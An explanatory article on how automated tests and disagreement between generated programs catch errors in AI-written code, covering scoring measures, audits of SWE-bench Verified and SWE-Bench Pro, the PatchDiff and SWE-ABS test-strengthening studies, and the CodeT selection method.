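# How well tests and disagreement between AI agents catch errors in AI-written code

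## How a check on generated code works and how it is scored

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write code from a plain-English request for a function or a bug fix. Coding agents are language models that can also open a project's files, edit them, run commands and hand in a finished change with little supervision. Much of the resulting code works, but some of it is wrong in ways a reader often can't spot at a glance, so teams check it before adding it to software that people depend on.

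For decades, the check on new code was mostly a colleague reading the change, alongside whatever tests the project had. Agents have made it hard for reviewers to keep up. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a study of 806 open-source projects in which the number of lines added rose 281% in the first month after developers adopted the Cursor agent, though the effect faded after two months. It also cites usage data from more than 10,000 developers, in which review time per proposed change rose 91% in teams that used AI heavily. This has led to interest in automated checks. Some run the code against tests, while others compare several attempts at the same job and treat a disagreement as a warning.

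### Test filtering and disagreement checks

Test filtering starts by sampling several programs from a model. The model picks each next piece of text partly at random, so asking it again to do the same task usually yields a different program. Each program or code change it proposes is a candidate, and a candidate that changes an existing codebase is a patch. A script then runs every candidate on a set of inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) uses the example of a function that decides whether a year is a leap year. For the input 1900, the expected output is "false", because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. A candidate that checks only divisibility by 4 returns "true" and fails. The system can then discard it, send it back to the model for repair with the failure message, or rank it below candidates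 that passed more tests.

A disagreement check needs no expected outputs. Several programs for the same task run on the same inputs, or several reviewing agents read the same patch, and the system acts only when the programs' outputs or the agents' reviews differ. The method for programs comes from differential testing, an old technique for finding bugs in compilers and databases. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains that if two programs that should follow the same specification return different outputs for one input, at least one of them has a bug. This assumes that the specification allows only one right answer. The difference doesn't show which program is wrong, so the system needs a majority vote, an arbiter who looks at both sides, or another round of review to decide.

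*CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark of security repairs, checked its own grading this way. Panels of AI judges and an automatic verifier assessed the patches, and a person reviewed the cases where the two disagreed. Both the judges and the verifier made mistakes. After some reviews, the benchmark added probes for incomplete repairs or replaced verifier checks that assumed one particular code structure. After others, it corrected the judges' instructions.

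A disagreement check misses a mistake that two programs share, because both return the same wrong output. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* about candidate programs from one model, which may share a misconception of the task.

### Where the expected output comes from

An oracle is whatever supplies the correct output for a test input. For a program that identifies leap years, the oracle is the calendar rule. For most real programs, nobody has the correct outputs already, and working them out takes a lot of effort. Software testers call this the oracle problem. A machine can generate millions of test inputs, but each is of little use without a way to check the result.

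Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies in which a language model writes the oracle or acts as one, and sorted them by what could justify the verdict. Six of the sources are a written specification, a separate implementation, an earlier version of the program, the current code itself, criteria supplied by a person, and a sign of trouble such as a crash. Language models added a seventh, the model's own knowledge with no document behind it. Just over half of the studies reached verdicts without a specification. Each source misses some kinds of error. For example, expected outputs taken from running the current code will catch later changes, but never a bug that is already there. Mughal and Bilal treat agreement among programs written by one model as a weaker form of comparison with a separate implementation, because such programs are less independent than two written by different teams. They base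 this ranking on a conceptual argument and did not measure it.

A model that writes tests can get the expected outputs wrong. *Toward Automated Validation of Language Model Synthesized Test Cases using Semantic Entropy* (Taherkhani, Shin and colleagues, 2024) shows four tests that GPT-4o wrote for a puzzle about finding the two vertical lines that would hold the most water between them. Two of the tests had wrong expected outputs, 8 where the answer is 20 and 18 where it is 25, so a correct program would fail both.

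Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, measured how much damage wrong expected outputs do. Models from the older Qwen2.5 family wrote test suites for the 164 short Python problems in the HumanEval+ benchmark, working from the problem descriptions alone. The researchers ran each suite on a pool of 1,560 correct and 904 wrong solutions. The suites rejected 94–98% of the wrong solutions but accepted only 19–42% of the correct ones. For one model's suites, the researchers then kept every test input and replaced each wrong expected output with whatever a trusted solution returned. The share of suites that accepted the trusted solution rose from 21% to 69%, and the repaired suites still caught about 95% of the wrong solutions. The model had picked good inputs but often got the expected outputs wrong.

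Newer models do better, but unevenly. *QTestBench* (2026) had models write tests for quantum-computing code and measured the share of correct code those tests accepted. The share was 0.96 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.83 for GPT-5.4, but 0.42 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.37 for Qwen3-Coder. Overall, these models were better at accepting correct code than at rejecting wrong code, the reverse of the Qwen2.5 pattern.

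### Counting the errors

A check can accept a wrong program, which is a false pass, or reject a correct one, which is a false rejection. *LLM-Based Test Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a function that must return a sorted copy of a list and leave the original unchanged. A test that checks only the returned list will give a false pass to a program that sorts the copy correctly but also changes the original. If two items in the list tie and the test requires an order for them that the task doesn't specify, the test will falsely reject a correct program that puts them in the other order.

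The catch rate, also called recall, is the share of wrong candidates that the check rejects. The false-pass rate is the share of wrong candidates that it accepts, so a check with a catch rate of 60% has a false-pass rate of 40%. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct candidates that the check rejects. Precision is the share of rejected candidates that are wrong.

The vocabulary varies between papers. Taherkhani and colleagues use "false positive" for defective code that passes, while a bug-finding tool's false positive is normally an alarm about good code. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, treats a test suite as a classifier that looks for correct programs, so its "true negative rate" is the same as the catch rate. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) uses a stricter measure, "verifier accuracy", which credits a suite for a problem only if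 it catches every known wrong solution. A suite that misses one wrong program out of fifty scores zero for that problem.

None of these numbers is enough on its own, since a check that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate. In *VerifierBench* (2026), model-written verifiers that rejected every test case of their task, good and bad alike, produced 88–96% of each model's false rejections. Scores also depend on which candidates are checked, because obvious errors are easier to catch than subtle ones. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) therefore compares verifiers on one fixed set of candidates. A verifier trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results, rejected 87.4% of the wrong repairs in that set, against 73.0% for one trained on examples.

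### Why precision depends on the candidates

In an invented example, a model produces 1,000 candidates, of which 400 are wrong. The check rejects 60% of the wrong candidates (240) and 10% of the correct ones (60), so 80% of its 300 rejections are right. It accepts the other 700, of which 160, or 23%, are wrong.

Suppose the check stays the same and only the model that writes the code changes, so that more or fewer of the 1,000 candidates are wrong.

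| Wrong candidates in 1,000 (invented) | Wrong ones rejected | Correct ones rejected | Precision | Wrong share of accepted code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30 | 95 | 24% | 2% |
| 100 | 60 | 90 | 40% | 5% |
| 400 | 240 | 60 | 80% | 23% |
| 700 | 420 | 30 | 93% | 51% |

If w is the share of wrong candidates, C the catch rate and F the false-rejection rate, then precision, the share of rejected candidates that are wrong, is wC / (wC + (1 − w)F). With these rates, once fewer than one candidate in seven is wrong, most rejected candidates are correct. A better code-writing model therefore lowers the precision of the same check, and a developer who sees three false alarms for every real bug will probably start ignoring it.

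The same arithmetic applies to real patches. In November 2026, Shen and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5, at medium effort, review 90 agent-written patches to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed a benchmark's own tests, but stronger tests, followed by a recheck of every label, marked 55 as wrong. The reviewer accepted 26 of those 55 and rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches. If one patch in six is wrong, roughly the rate among such Django patches, then 90.9% of the patches it accepts are correct, against 83.3% with no reviewer. If half are wrong, 66.6% of the patches it accepts are correct. At the same error rates, about 65% of its rejections are right when one patch in six is wrong, and about 90% when half are.

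The tests used to label patches wrong are open to dispute. Another run of Claude Opus 5.5 examined the 55 wrong patches and judged that for 32 of them, the original bug report did not require what the failing test checked. Some of the reviewer's false passes may therefore have been correct decisions.

### Faults that few inputs reveal

Tests also miss bugs when none of their inputs trigger them. If a fault shows up on a fraction p of all possible inputs, one randomly drawn input misses it with probability 1 − p, and n such inputs all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one exposes it is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^n, the formula that *Toward Cost-effective Adaptive Random Testing* (2023) gives for random testing. With p = 1% and n = 200, that is about 87%. It takes 1/p tests on average to see the first failure, here 100, but *Is Parallel Programming Hard* (2017) calculates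 that 99% confidence at a 1% failure rate takes 458 runs. If one input in a thousand triggers the fault, 200 tests expose it only 18% of the time.

All of this assumes that the inputs are drawn independently and that failures are detected. If the program returns a wrong number and no oracle can supply the correct one, the fault goes undetected. A disagreement check detects the fault only if another program behaves differently on the same input.

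The formula also explains why adding tests may raise the catch rate only slowly. In another invented example, half of the wrong candidates fail on 10% of inputs and the other half on 0.1%. Two hundred random tests catch practically all of the first half and 18% of the second, for a catch rate of 59%. Doubling the number of tests raises it only to about 66%. Almost all the wrong candidates that still pass are ones that rarely fail, so more random tests will be slow to find the bugs left in the accepted code.

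### Rejecting, choosing and advising

Studies often report that tests "improve" generated code without saying how the system used the results. In their survey of test-driven methods, Liang and colleagues distinguish using tests to select code from using test results to repair it, because the test affects a different decision in each case. Simply rejecting code that fails is another use.

If the check is a gate, it should be scored by its catch rate and false-rejection rate, read together with the share of incoming candidates that are wrong. If the system must choose one of several candidates, the score should be how often the chosen one is correct. He and colleagues point out that many papers instead report pass@k, a more flattering measure that counts a task as solved if any of k candidates is correct. A user who receives one program benefits only if that program is correct. Pass@k is better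 treated as an upper limit for any method of choosing, with a random pick as the natural baseline.

Tests that work poorly as a gate can still be useful for choosing between programs. Suppose a model writes ten tests and gets two expected outputs wrong. A correct program passes eight, and some wrong program passes five. A gate that requires a program to pass all ten rejects both, while a selector that keeps the program with the highest score picks the correct one.

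The results of a check can also be used to fix the code. The system runs the candidate, collects the failing input, the expected output and the actual output, and asks the model for a revision. The method is scored by comparing the pass rate on hidden tests before and after revision. Chen, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisit Self-Debugging with Self-Generated Tests for Code Generation*, tried this with GPT-4o and other models. With trusted tests, two rounds of revision raised GPT-4o's pass rate on HumanEval+ from 87.8% to 92.1%. When the models wrote the tests themselves, the method worked poorly on short problems like these but showed some promise on harder contest problems. If a test has the wrong expected output, a correct program is sent back for revision, and the model has to notice that the test is wrong.

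Such a retry is worthwhile only if it is expected to repair more programs than it breaks. Hegde (2026), in *Detection Is Not Enough*, calls R the rate at which a retry repairs a wrong answer and D the rate at which it damages a correct one. If a fraction π of the flagged answers are wrong, the expected gain per flag is πR − (1 − π)D, which is positive only when π exceeds D/(R + D). Since π is the precision of the check, this condition can be applied to the invented example. If R = 20% and D = 10%, precision must be above 33%. The check easily exceeds that when 400 of 1,000 candidates are wrong. When only 50 are wrong, its 125 flags lead to six repairs and nine or ten newly broken programs.

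Hegde's own measurements used LLaMA-2-7B, an old and weak model, on school maths problems, where a retry fixed only 12.3% of wrong answers. Hegde estimates that a perfect detector would have recovered 66 of 1,319 questions with the same number of retries.

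## SWE-bench Verified: tests written by developers

Test filtering should work best when the people who write the tests know the codebase and have already fixed the bug. SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark for coding agents, has 500 tasks with tests like this. Each task starts from a GitHub issue (a bug report or a request for a change) about one of 12 open-source Python projects, including Django, the symbolic-maths library SymPy and the plotting library Matplotlib. A developer later resolved the issue with a pull request (a proposed change to the project) that contained both a fix and tests for it. The benchmark uses the fix as its reference solution and the tests as its filter.

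OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) explains that an agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Once the agent submits a patch, a script runs two sets of tests on the patched code. The FAIL_TO_PASS tests fail on the old code and pass on the developer's fix, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. The PASS_TO_PASS tests pass before and after the fix, so a patch that makes one fail has broken something that used to work. The benchmark accepts a patch only if it passes every test in both sets.

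In one simple task, a SymPy function crashes on the input "(2*x)/(x-1)", and the test checks that the function returns the right expression for that input, so any sensible fix will pass. Many tasks in the original SWE-bench, released in 2023, were much less fair. One issue reported that a function in the machine-learning library scikit-learn ignored its "copy" option. To pass the test, a patch had to raise a deprecation warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had agreed on in a discussion the agent couldn't see.

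OpenAI therefore had 93 Python developers screen 1,699 of the original tasks. Three people rated each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious problem. The reviewers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague issue descriptions. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the sample. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from the remainder, so they had already passed one check for unfair tests.

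### Patches that pass and are still wrong

The benchmark runs only the test files that the developer edited in the pull request, so it can miss a patch that breaks something other test files cover. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, measured how often this happens. They ran every test file in the project on 877 patches that had passed the benchmark's tests (311 from the agent CodeStory, 301 from Learn-by-Interact and 265 from OpenHands).

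Sixty-eight of the patches (7.8%) failed at least one test that the reference solution passes. Wang and colleagues left out tests that fail at random, and patches that broke only style rules such as a ban on trailing spaces, so these 68 broke working features. In one of them, CodeStory changed how Django encodes session data in an older format, and the result didn't work with Django's existing decoding function. Django already had a test for that function, in a file that the benchmark didn't run. Running the whole suite would catch all 68 without anyone writing a new test.

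Some wrong patches also pass the full suite. To find them, Wang and colleagues built PatchDiff, which uses a language model to write tests that distinguish a patch from the reference solution. PatchDiff first runs the project's own tests and records which functions they call on the way to the changed code. It picks up to ten functions that the developers' tests call directly, on the assumption that developers have definite expectations of how these behave. For each function, it gives the model the patch and the reference solution with the surrounding code, and prompts it to write a test that passes on one version and fails on the other. The model, GPT-4o mini (a small model from 2024), makes ten attempts per function and has two rounds to repair tests that fail on both versions. PatchDiff then runs each remaining test 20 times on each version and keeps only those that pass every time on one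 and fail at least once on the other.

In one SymPy issue, creating a point with integer coordinates wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates when automatic simplification was off. CodeStory's patch fixed the crash by skipping the check for imaginary coordinates whenever simplification was off, and it passed the benchmark's tests. PatchDiff produced a test that creates a point with an imaginary coordinate in the same mode. The reference solution correctly raises the error, but CodeStory's patch accepts the invalid point.

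PatchDiff found that 260 of the 877 patches, or 29.6%, behaved differently from the reference solution on some input. The issue may allow both behaviours, so this is not the share of wrong patches. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 by hand. They judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be correct, and could not decide about the other 51.

| Result for the 877 accepted patches | Patches | What it establishes |
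|---|---|---|
| Fails the developers' full test suite | 68 (7.8%) | The patch broke an existing feature |
| Behaves differently from the reference solution on a PatchDiff test | 260 (29.6%) | A difference, which may or may not be an error |
| Inspected by hand, from the 260 | 77 | 22 wrong, 4 correct, 51 undecided |
| Estimated to be wrong in all | about 97 (11%) | An extrapolation from the hand inspection |

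A Matplotlib patch shows why so many cases remained undecided. The issue reported a crash when a user saved a figure with pickle, Python's standard way of storing objects. CodeStory's patch fixed the crash by leaving the figure's canvas, the surface it draws on, empty after loading. The developer's fix keeps the canvas available. The issue doesn't specify which behaviour is right. Of the four patches that Wang and colleagues cleared, two differed from the reference solution because it changed something unrelated to the issue, and two because PatchDiff used inputs for which the program has no defined behaviour.

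For the last row of the table, Wang and colleagues assumed that the 260 patches contain wrong ones at the same rate as the 77, which gives about 74 wrong patches. They added 23 patches that fail the full suite but that PatchDiff had not flagged. By this estimate, the benchmark overstated the agents' success rates by 6.4 percentage points on average (the abstract gives 6.2). The estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. If all of them were wrong, the share of wrong patches would be about 31% instead of 11%. The 28.6% judged wrong also comes from a small sample, with a margin of error of about nine points either way. And a patch for which PatchDiff found no difference may still be wrong, since GPT-4o mini may not have found an input that reveals the difference.

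Half of the 22 wrong patches broke a feature unrelated to the issue, and another six fixed the bug for only some valid inputs. Eleven of the 22 passed the developers' full suite, so running more of the existing tests would not have caught those.

### Tests built to catch wrong patches

In *SWE-ABS* (March 2026), Yu, Cao and colleagues went further and strengthened the tests for each task, so that the same tougher suite could grade every agent. Their system, also called SWE-ABS, shows GPT-5 the issue, the reference solution and the developer's own tests, and has it write the new tests. It works in two stages.

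The coverage stage looks for changed code that no test runs. GPT-5 writes tests, then revises those that depend too closely on the reference solution. SWE-ABS traces data and control flow between the lines the fix changed and the other lines of the same function or class. It checks which of these lines the tests run and asks GPT-5 for tests that run the others.

A test can run a line of code without detecting that it gives the wrong answer. In its adversarial stage, SWE-ABS therefore uses GPT-5 to write a deliberately wrong patch, known in software testing as a mutant, that is related to the issue but still passes the developer's tests. A majority vote of three model judgments decides whether the mutant is relevant and whether it behaves differently from the reference solution. If a wrong mutant also passes the improved tests, GPT-5 writes a test that the reference solution passes and the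 mutant fails.

One issue concerned the astronomy library Astropy, which reads files in a format called QDP. The format ignores capitalisation, but Astropy's reader accepted only upper-case commands and only "NO" as the marker for a missing value. The reference solution ignores case everywhere. GPT-5's mutant accepted "NO" and "no" but not "No". It passed because the developer's tests contained only the first two spellings. A test that includes "No" catches this mutant and any agent's solution with the same mistake.

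Yu and colleagues ran the new tests on 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The patches came from the 30 highest-ranked agents on the benchmark's public leaderboard at the end of 2025. The stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, or 19.8%. In 251 of the 500 tasks, at least one previously accepted patch failed. The agents' scores fell by an average of 14.6 percentage points. The top-ranked agent, TRAE running ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-Code model, fell from 78.8% to 62.2% and dropped to fifth place.

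The initial GPT-5 tests rejected at least one accepted patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for uncovered code raised this to 198, and adding tests aimed at mutants raised it to 251. Filling gaps in coverage helped little here, which fits the earlier point that a test can run a faulty line without checking its result.

The number of false passes a study finds also depends heavily on how thoroughly its tests check the patches. An earlier project, UTBoost, also used a language model to add tests, but they rejected only 105 of the same 11,041 patches. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a review of such audits, notes that UTBoost also found that the scripts that read the test logs sometimes misread them. Repairing those scripts changed the verdict on 79 patches for SWE-bench Verified, without any added tests.

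None of these studies reports a catch rate for the developers' tests, because the researchers looked only at patches that had passed, but a rough estimate is possible. The three agents that Wang and colleagues studied made 1,500 attempts, and the benchmark rejected 623. If all 623 were wrong and 97 wrong patches passed, the tests caught about 87% of the wrong attempts. The same calculation for the 30 newer agents, with 3,959 failed attempts out of 15,000 and 2,184 false passes, gives about 64%. Part of the gap arises because SWE-ABS found more of the errors. The tests may also catch a smaller share of the newer agents' errors, since agents that rarely make obvious mistakes leave a larger share of subtle ones. Both estimates assume that every rejected patch was wrong, but OpenAI's audit shows that some were not.

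Tests also cover only part of what maintainers look for in a change. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, maintainers who reviewed patches for the research organisation METR would have rejected about half of those that passed the benchmark.

### Correct patches that fail

The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to early 2026. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit OpenAI ran to find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they reported.

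OpenAI found serious faults in the tests or task descriptions of at least 82 of the 138 audited tasks (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow, requiring a particular implementation and rejecting others that work. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for behaviour that the description never asked for. Another 5.1% had assorted faults.

A task from Pylint, a tool that checks Python code for errors, has a test that is too narrow. The task is to make Pylint's code-diagram tool read Python's type hints, which are optional labels for the kind of value a variable holds. The developer's fix happened to add a helper function named "get_annotation", and the test file imports that function by name. A patch that reads type hints correctly but has no function with that name fails before any test runs, because the import raises an error.

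One SymPy task has tests that cover more than its description. The issue reports that a function for solving equations in modular arithmetic sometimes leaves out the root zero. The developer's pull request fixed this bug and two others reported in the same function. The benchmark took the task description from only one of the three reports, but took the tests from the whole pull request. Models often fixed the described bug and failed the tests for the other two.

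The 59.4% applies only to the audited tasks. OpenAI picked tasks that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one of the main reasons a strong model fails, so flawed tasks were much more likely to be selected. Wu and colleagues note that a figure for the whole benchmark would need a representative sample. At least 16.4% of the benchmark is flawed, since the audit found 82 flawed tasks and the benchmark has 500, even if the 362 unaudited tasks are all fair.

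Both numbers count tasks, not correct patches, so neither is a false-rejection rate. A narrow test may reject nearly every correct patch in one task and only a few in another. Measuring the rate would require collecting correct patches independently of the tests and seeing how many fail, which OpenAI did not do.

Narrow tests also favor models that were trained on the developer's fix over models that solve the problem in their own way. The projects and their fixes are public, and a model trained on a fix can reproduce the names the tests expect. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one Django task, the tests need a parameter called "edit_only" that the issue doesn't clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned the parameter and dated it to around Django version 4.1, apparently from release notes in its training data. For these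 reasons OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro.

Five months after that advice, in July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken as well. An automated pipeline with a researcher's final check marked 200 tasks as broken, and a separate review by experienced engineers marked 249. Some tests were too strict, while others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the pipeline did so for 4.1%. Yu and colleagues had meanwhile tried SWE-ABS on 150 SWE-Bench Pro tasks for which at least one agent had a passing patch, and in 97 of them the stronger tests rejected at least one such patch. Reviewers who read a test file will often find it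 reasonable until an actual wrong patch shows what is missing.

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation, but AI companies still publish the scores with footnotes, according to Ganhotra (2026) in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, for example, it noted that its checks for memorisation had flagged some of the problems in both benchmarks.

### Why stronger tests can reject more correct code

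The benchmark accepts a patch only if it passes every test. Wu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed set of patches, adding a test can therefore only shrink the accepted group or leave it unchanged. An extra test thus cannot increase false passes or reduce false rejections. Reducing false rejections requires loosening or deleting a test, which may let wrong patches back in.

Whether a new test rejects mostly wrong patches depends on its expected output, which in both PatchDiff and SWE-ABS ultimately comes from the reference solution. A developer's fix does what the issue asked for, but it also contains choices that nobody asked for, such as the wording of an error message or the name of a helper function. A model that writes many tests from the fix will turn some of these choices into requirements, and those tests can reject correct patches.

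SWE-ABS has several defences against this. During the coverage stage, GPT-5 reviews its own tests for exact error messages, for a fixed order where the issue requires none, and for other signs of copying. In one Astropy task about a confusing error message for missing columns, GPT-5's first test compared the whole message word for word. After the review, the test checked only for a few key words and the names of the columns involved.

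The adversarial stage provides a second defence against tests that are too narrow. If a mutant behaves just like the reference solution but fails a test, GPT-5 loosens the test. This depends on the model's judgment of which mutants are equivalent, and that judgment agreed with human labels on 98 of 100 sampled mutants. The stage has few chances to catch narrow tests, because SWE-ABS generates at most two mutants per task and is designed to generate wrong patches, so equivalent ones turn up only by accident. Yu and colleagues describe one equivalent mutant that can't expose a narrow test, because it differs from the developer's fix only by a missing comment, which no test would detect.

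After both stages, Yu and colleagues read the tests for all 500 tasks and found that 53 still had tests tied to the reference solution. One of these tasks came from the testing tool pytest, which crashed when it tried to print certain binary values. The developer's fix printed them safely and also cut the output to 42 characters. The generated test required output of at most 42 characters, a limit the issue doesn't mention, so a fix that used pytest's default limit of 240 could fail.

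Yu and colleagues revised or removed such tests by hand before reporting the 2,184 rejections. They describe 53 out of 500 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%, using "false negative" to mean a false rejection. Wu and colleagues point out that this is a share of tasks and doesn't measure how many correct patches the tests rejected. Without those 53 tasks, the stronger tests reject 1,683 patches, or 15.2% of the 11,041. This figure is safer to quote because it doesn't depend on the hand corrections.

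Some of those rejections are still debatable. One issue asked Django to pass database passwords to a PostgreSQL program through an environment variable, which must be text. The developer's fix converts the password to text. Twenty-five accepted patches skip the conversion and fail the new test, which uses a number as the password. Without the conversion, numeric passwords could cause a real crash, but the issue as Yu and colleagues summarise it doesn't mention them, and OpenAI's reviewers might well have called the test too wide.

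Yu and colleagues also had two people classify 100 of the rejected patches by type of error. They labelled 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes, and put the rest in smaller categories. There was no category for correct patches that the tests had wrongly rejected, so the results don't show how many there were.

On a fixed set of patches, stronger tests only change which ones pass. When an agent uses them during a repair, they also change which patches it writes, and they take up time. Wu and colleagues cite an older study of automatic repair on small programs, in which larger test suites led to fewer patches that passed the tests without being correct, but could also reduce the number of correct fixes when computing resources were limited. SWE-ABS also needs a reference solution, which a team with an unfixed bug doesn't have. Agents can write tests from the issue alone, but the expected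 outputs then depend on how well they understood it.

SWE-ABS also leaves the developers' narrow tests unchanged. Yu and colleagues re-tested only patches that had already passed the original tests, so they could lower an agent's score but never raise it. In the Astropy task about missing columns, the developer's test still compares the error message word for word. A patch with a clear but slightly different message fails that test, so it is never run against the more tolerant test that GPT-5 wrote.

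## CodeT: tests written by the model that wrote the code

A team that has neither tests nor a trusted fix can ask the model that writes the code to write the tests too. In *CODET* (2023), Chen, Zhang and colleagues used such tests to choose one program out of many. They first posted the method in July 2022 as *CodeT*, and later work on model-written tests still builds on it.

CodeT gives the model a problem description and samples 100 candidate solutions. It then prompts the model with the same description, followed by an empty function, a comment about checking its correctness, and the word "assert", which begins a one-line Python test. The model completes the test with an input and an expected output. CodeT samples 100 continuations and keeps up to five tests from each, so one problem can have 500 tests. Chen and colleagues removed the worked examples from the descriptions beforehand, because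 the model could otherwise copy tests already known to be correct.

CodeT runs every candidate program on every test and groups the programs that pass exactly the same tests. A group's score is the number of programs in it multiplied by the number of tests they pass. CodeT returns any program from the group with the highest score.

### An example with one wrong test

Suppose a model writes five candidates for the leap-year function. Programs A, B and C follow the full rule. D checks only whether the year is divisible by 4. E adds the exception for century years but omits the rule that years divisible by 400 are leap years. The model also writes four tests, one of which wrongly expects "false" for the year 2000.

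| Program | 2024: true | 2023: false | 1900: false | 2000: false (wrong test) | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | pass | pass | pass | fail | 3 programs × 3 tests = 9 |
| D | pass | pass | fail | fail | 1 × 2 = 2 |
| E | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 × 4 = 4 |

A gate that requires a program to pass all four tests would accept only E, an incorrect program, and picking the program that passes the most tests would also return E. CodeT returns a correct program because A, B and C agree. Correct programs give the same outputs, so a wrong test lowers their group's score but can't split the group.

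The choice depends on how often the model makes each mistake. If it had written the full rule twice and made E's mistake twice, E's group would win by 8 to 6. Chen and colleagues assume this is rare because wrong programs vary a lot, so two of them seldom pass the same tests by chance. They also assume that the model samples programs and tests independently.

The CodeT experiments used the square root of the number of programs instead, to give more weight to the number of tests passed than to the number of programs that agree. In the example, the correct group then scores 5.2 and E scores 4. The square root did at least as well as the plain product.

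One problem in HumanEval, the older version of HumanEval+ with fewer tests, is to check whether all numbers in a list are below a threshold. The model code-cushman-001 wrote 30 programs that wrongly accept a number equal to the threshold, and they passed 226 of the tests it wrote. Its 61 correct programs passed only 218, but CodeT ranked them first because there were more of them.

### The 2022 result and the benchmark since

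OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the strongest model that Chen and colleagues tried, solved 47.0% of the HumanEval problems when it wrote one program per problem, always taking the most probable next piece of text. Using CodeT to choose among 100 candidates raised this to 65.8%, a gain of 18.8 points. That was more than 20 points above the best earlier result. At least one of the 100 candidates was correct for 92.1% of the problems, so CodeT often failed to choose a correct program when one was available. Ten tests per problem were enough for about half of the gain.

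The method helped less on problems the model rarely solved. The share solved rose from 1.8% to 2.2% on the hardest level of the APPS benchmark, which is made up of competition problems, and from 0.7% to 2.1% on CodeContests, another set of competition problems.

HumanEval has since become too easy to show such gains. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks benchmark scores, lists 93.4% for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 94.5% for Kimi K2 0905 a month later, so choosing among candidates could now add only a few points. Some of its problems have also leaked into training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) includes HumanEval among the benchmarks it examines, and recalculates scores with every leaked problem counted as a failure. *Beyond Passing Tests*, a review from October 2026, describes HumanEval+ as useful only for comparison with earlier work.

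Researchers still use CodeT. *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026) compares a newer method with it on HumanEval+ and on the contest problems of LiveCodeBench, where it reduces the number of tests per problem from 500 to 100 because the problems are longer. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reverses the method, using the agreement between programs and tests to discard bad tests.

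### A wrong expected output rejects correct code

The model's tests are often wrong. Taherkhani and colleagues ran GPT-4o's tests on the benchmarks' own solutions and found 83% of them valid on HumanEval, 75% on LeetCode problems and 57% on TestEval, a benchmark for test writing. If each test had an 83% chance of being valid and errors were independent, a correct program would pass ten out of ten tests only about 16% of the time. Even if 95% of tests were valid, requiring a program to pass all ten would reject a correct one 40% of the time.

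Newer models have the same problem on larger tasks. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (November 2026) had four recent models write test suites for coding requests in software repositories from the specification alone. The study then ran each suite on a correct implementation written by a person and, if the model had itself written a wrong implementation of the request, on wrong implementations too.

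| Model | Suites that rejected the correct implementation | Suites that rejected wrong implementations | Repositories with a wrong implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 44% | 13% | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 65% | 69% | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 70% | 51% | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 58% | 84% | 20 |

The suites from Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 rejected correct code more often than wrong code. The rejection rates for wrong code come from few repositories and are very uncertain (the 95% interval for GPT-5.6 runs from 23% to 78%), but all of these suites reject too much correct code to be used as a gate.

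CodeT tolerates some wrong tests, because a wrong test that no candidate passes adds nothing to any group's score. The harmful tests are those that a wrong candidate passes and the reference solution fails. Chen and colleagues call these tests toxic, and the test for the year 2000 in the example is one of them. Better tests made a large difference. The open model CodeGen-Mono-16B ended up with a correct program on 36.7% of HumanEval problems when it used its own tests, and on 47.7% when it used tests written by code-davinci-002.

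### A program and a test share a misreading

A model's tests can share a misconception with its programs, so that wrong programs pass. Chen and colleagues examined 53 HumanEval problems for which code-cushman-001 had written a correct program but CodeT had ranked another group of programs first. They attributed four fifths of these failures to the model misunderstanding the problem description, and the rest to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, corner cases that no test covered and missing import statements.

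One of the ambiguous problems asks for a list sorted in ascending order if "sum( first index value, last index value)" is odd, and in descending order if it is even, meaning the first value plus the last. Four programs added up the whole list instead and passed 138 tests, while three correct programs passed 158. When the score was the number of tests passed times the square root of the number of programs, the wrong group won by 276 to 274 because it had one more program.

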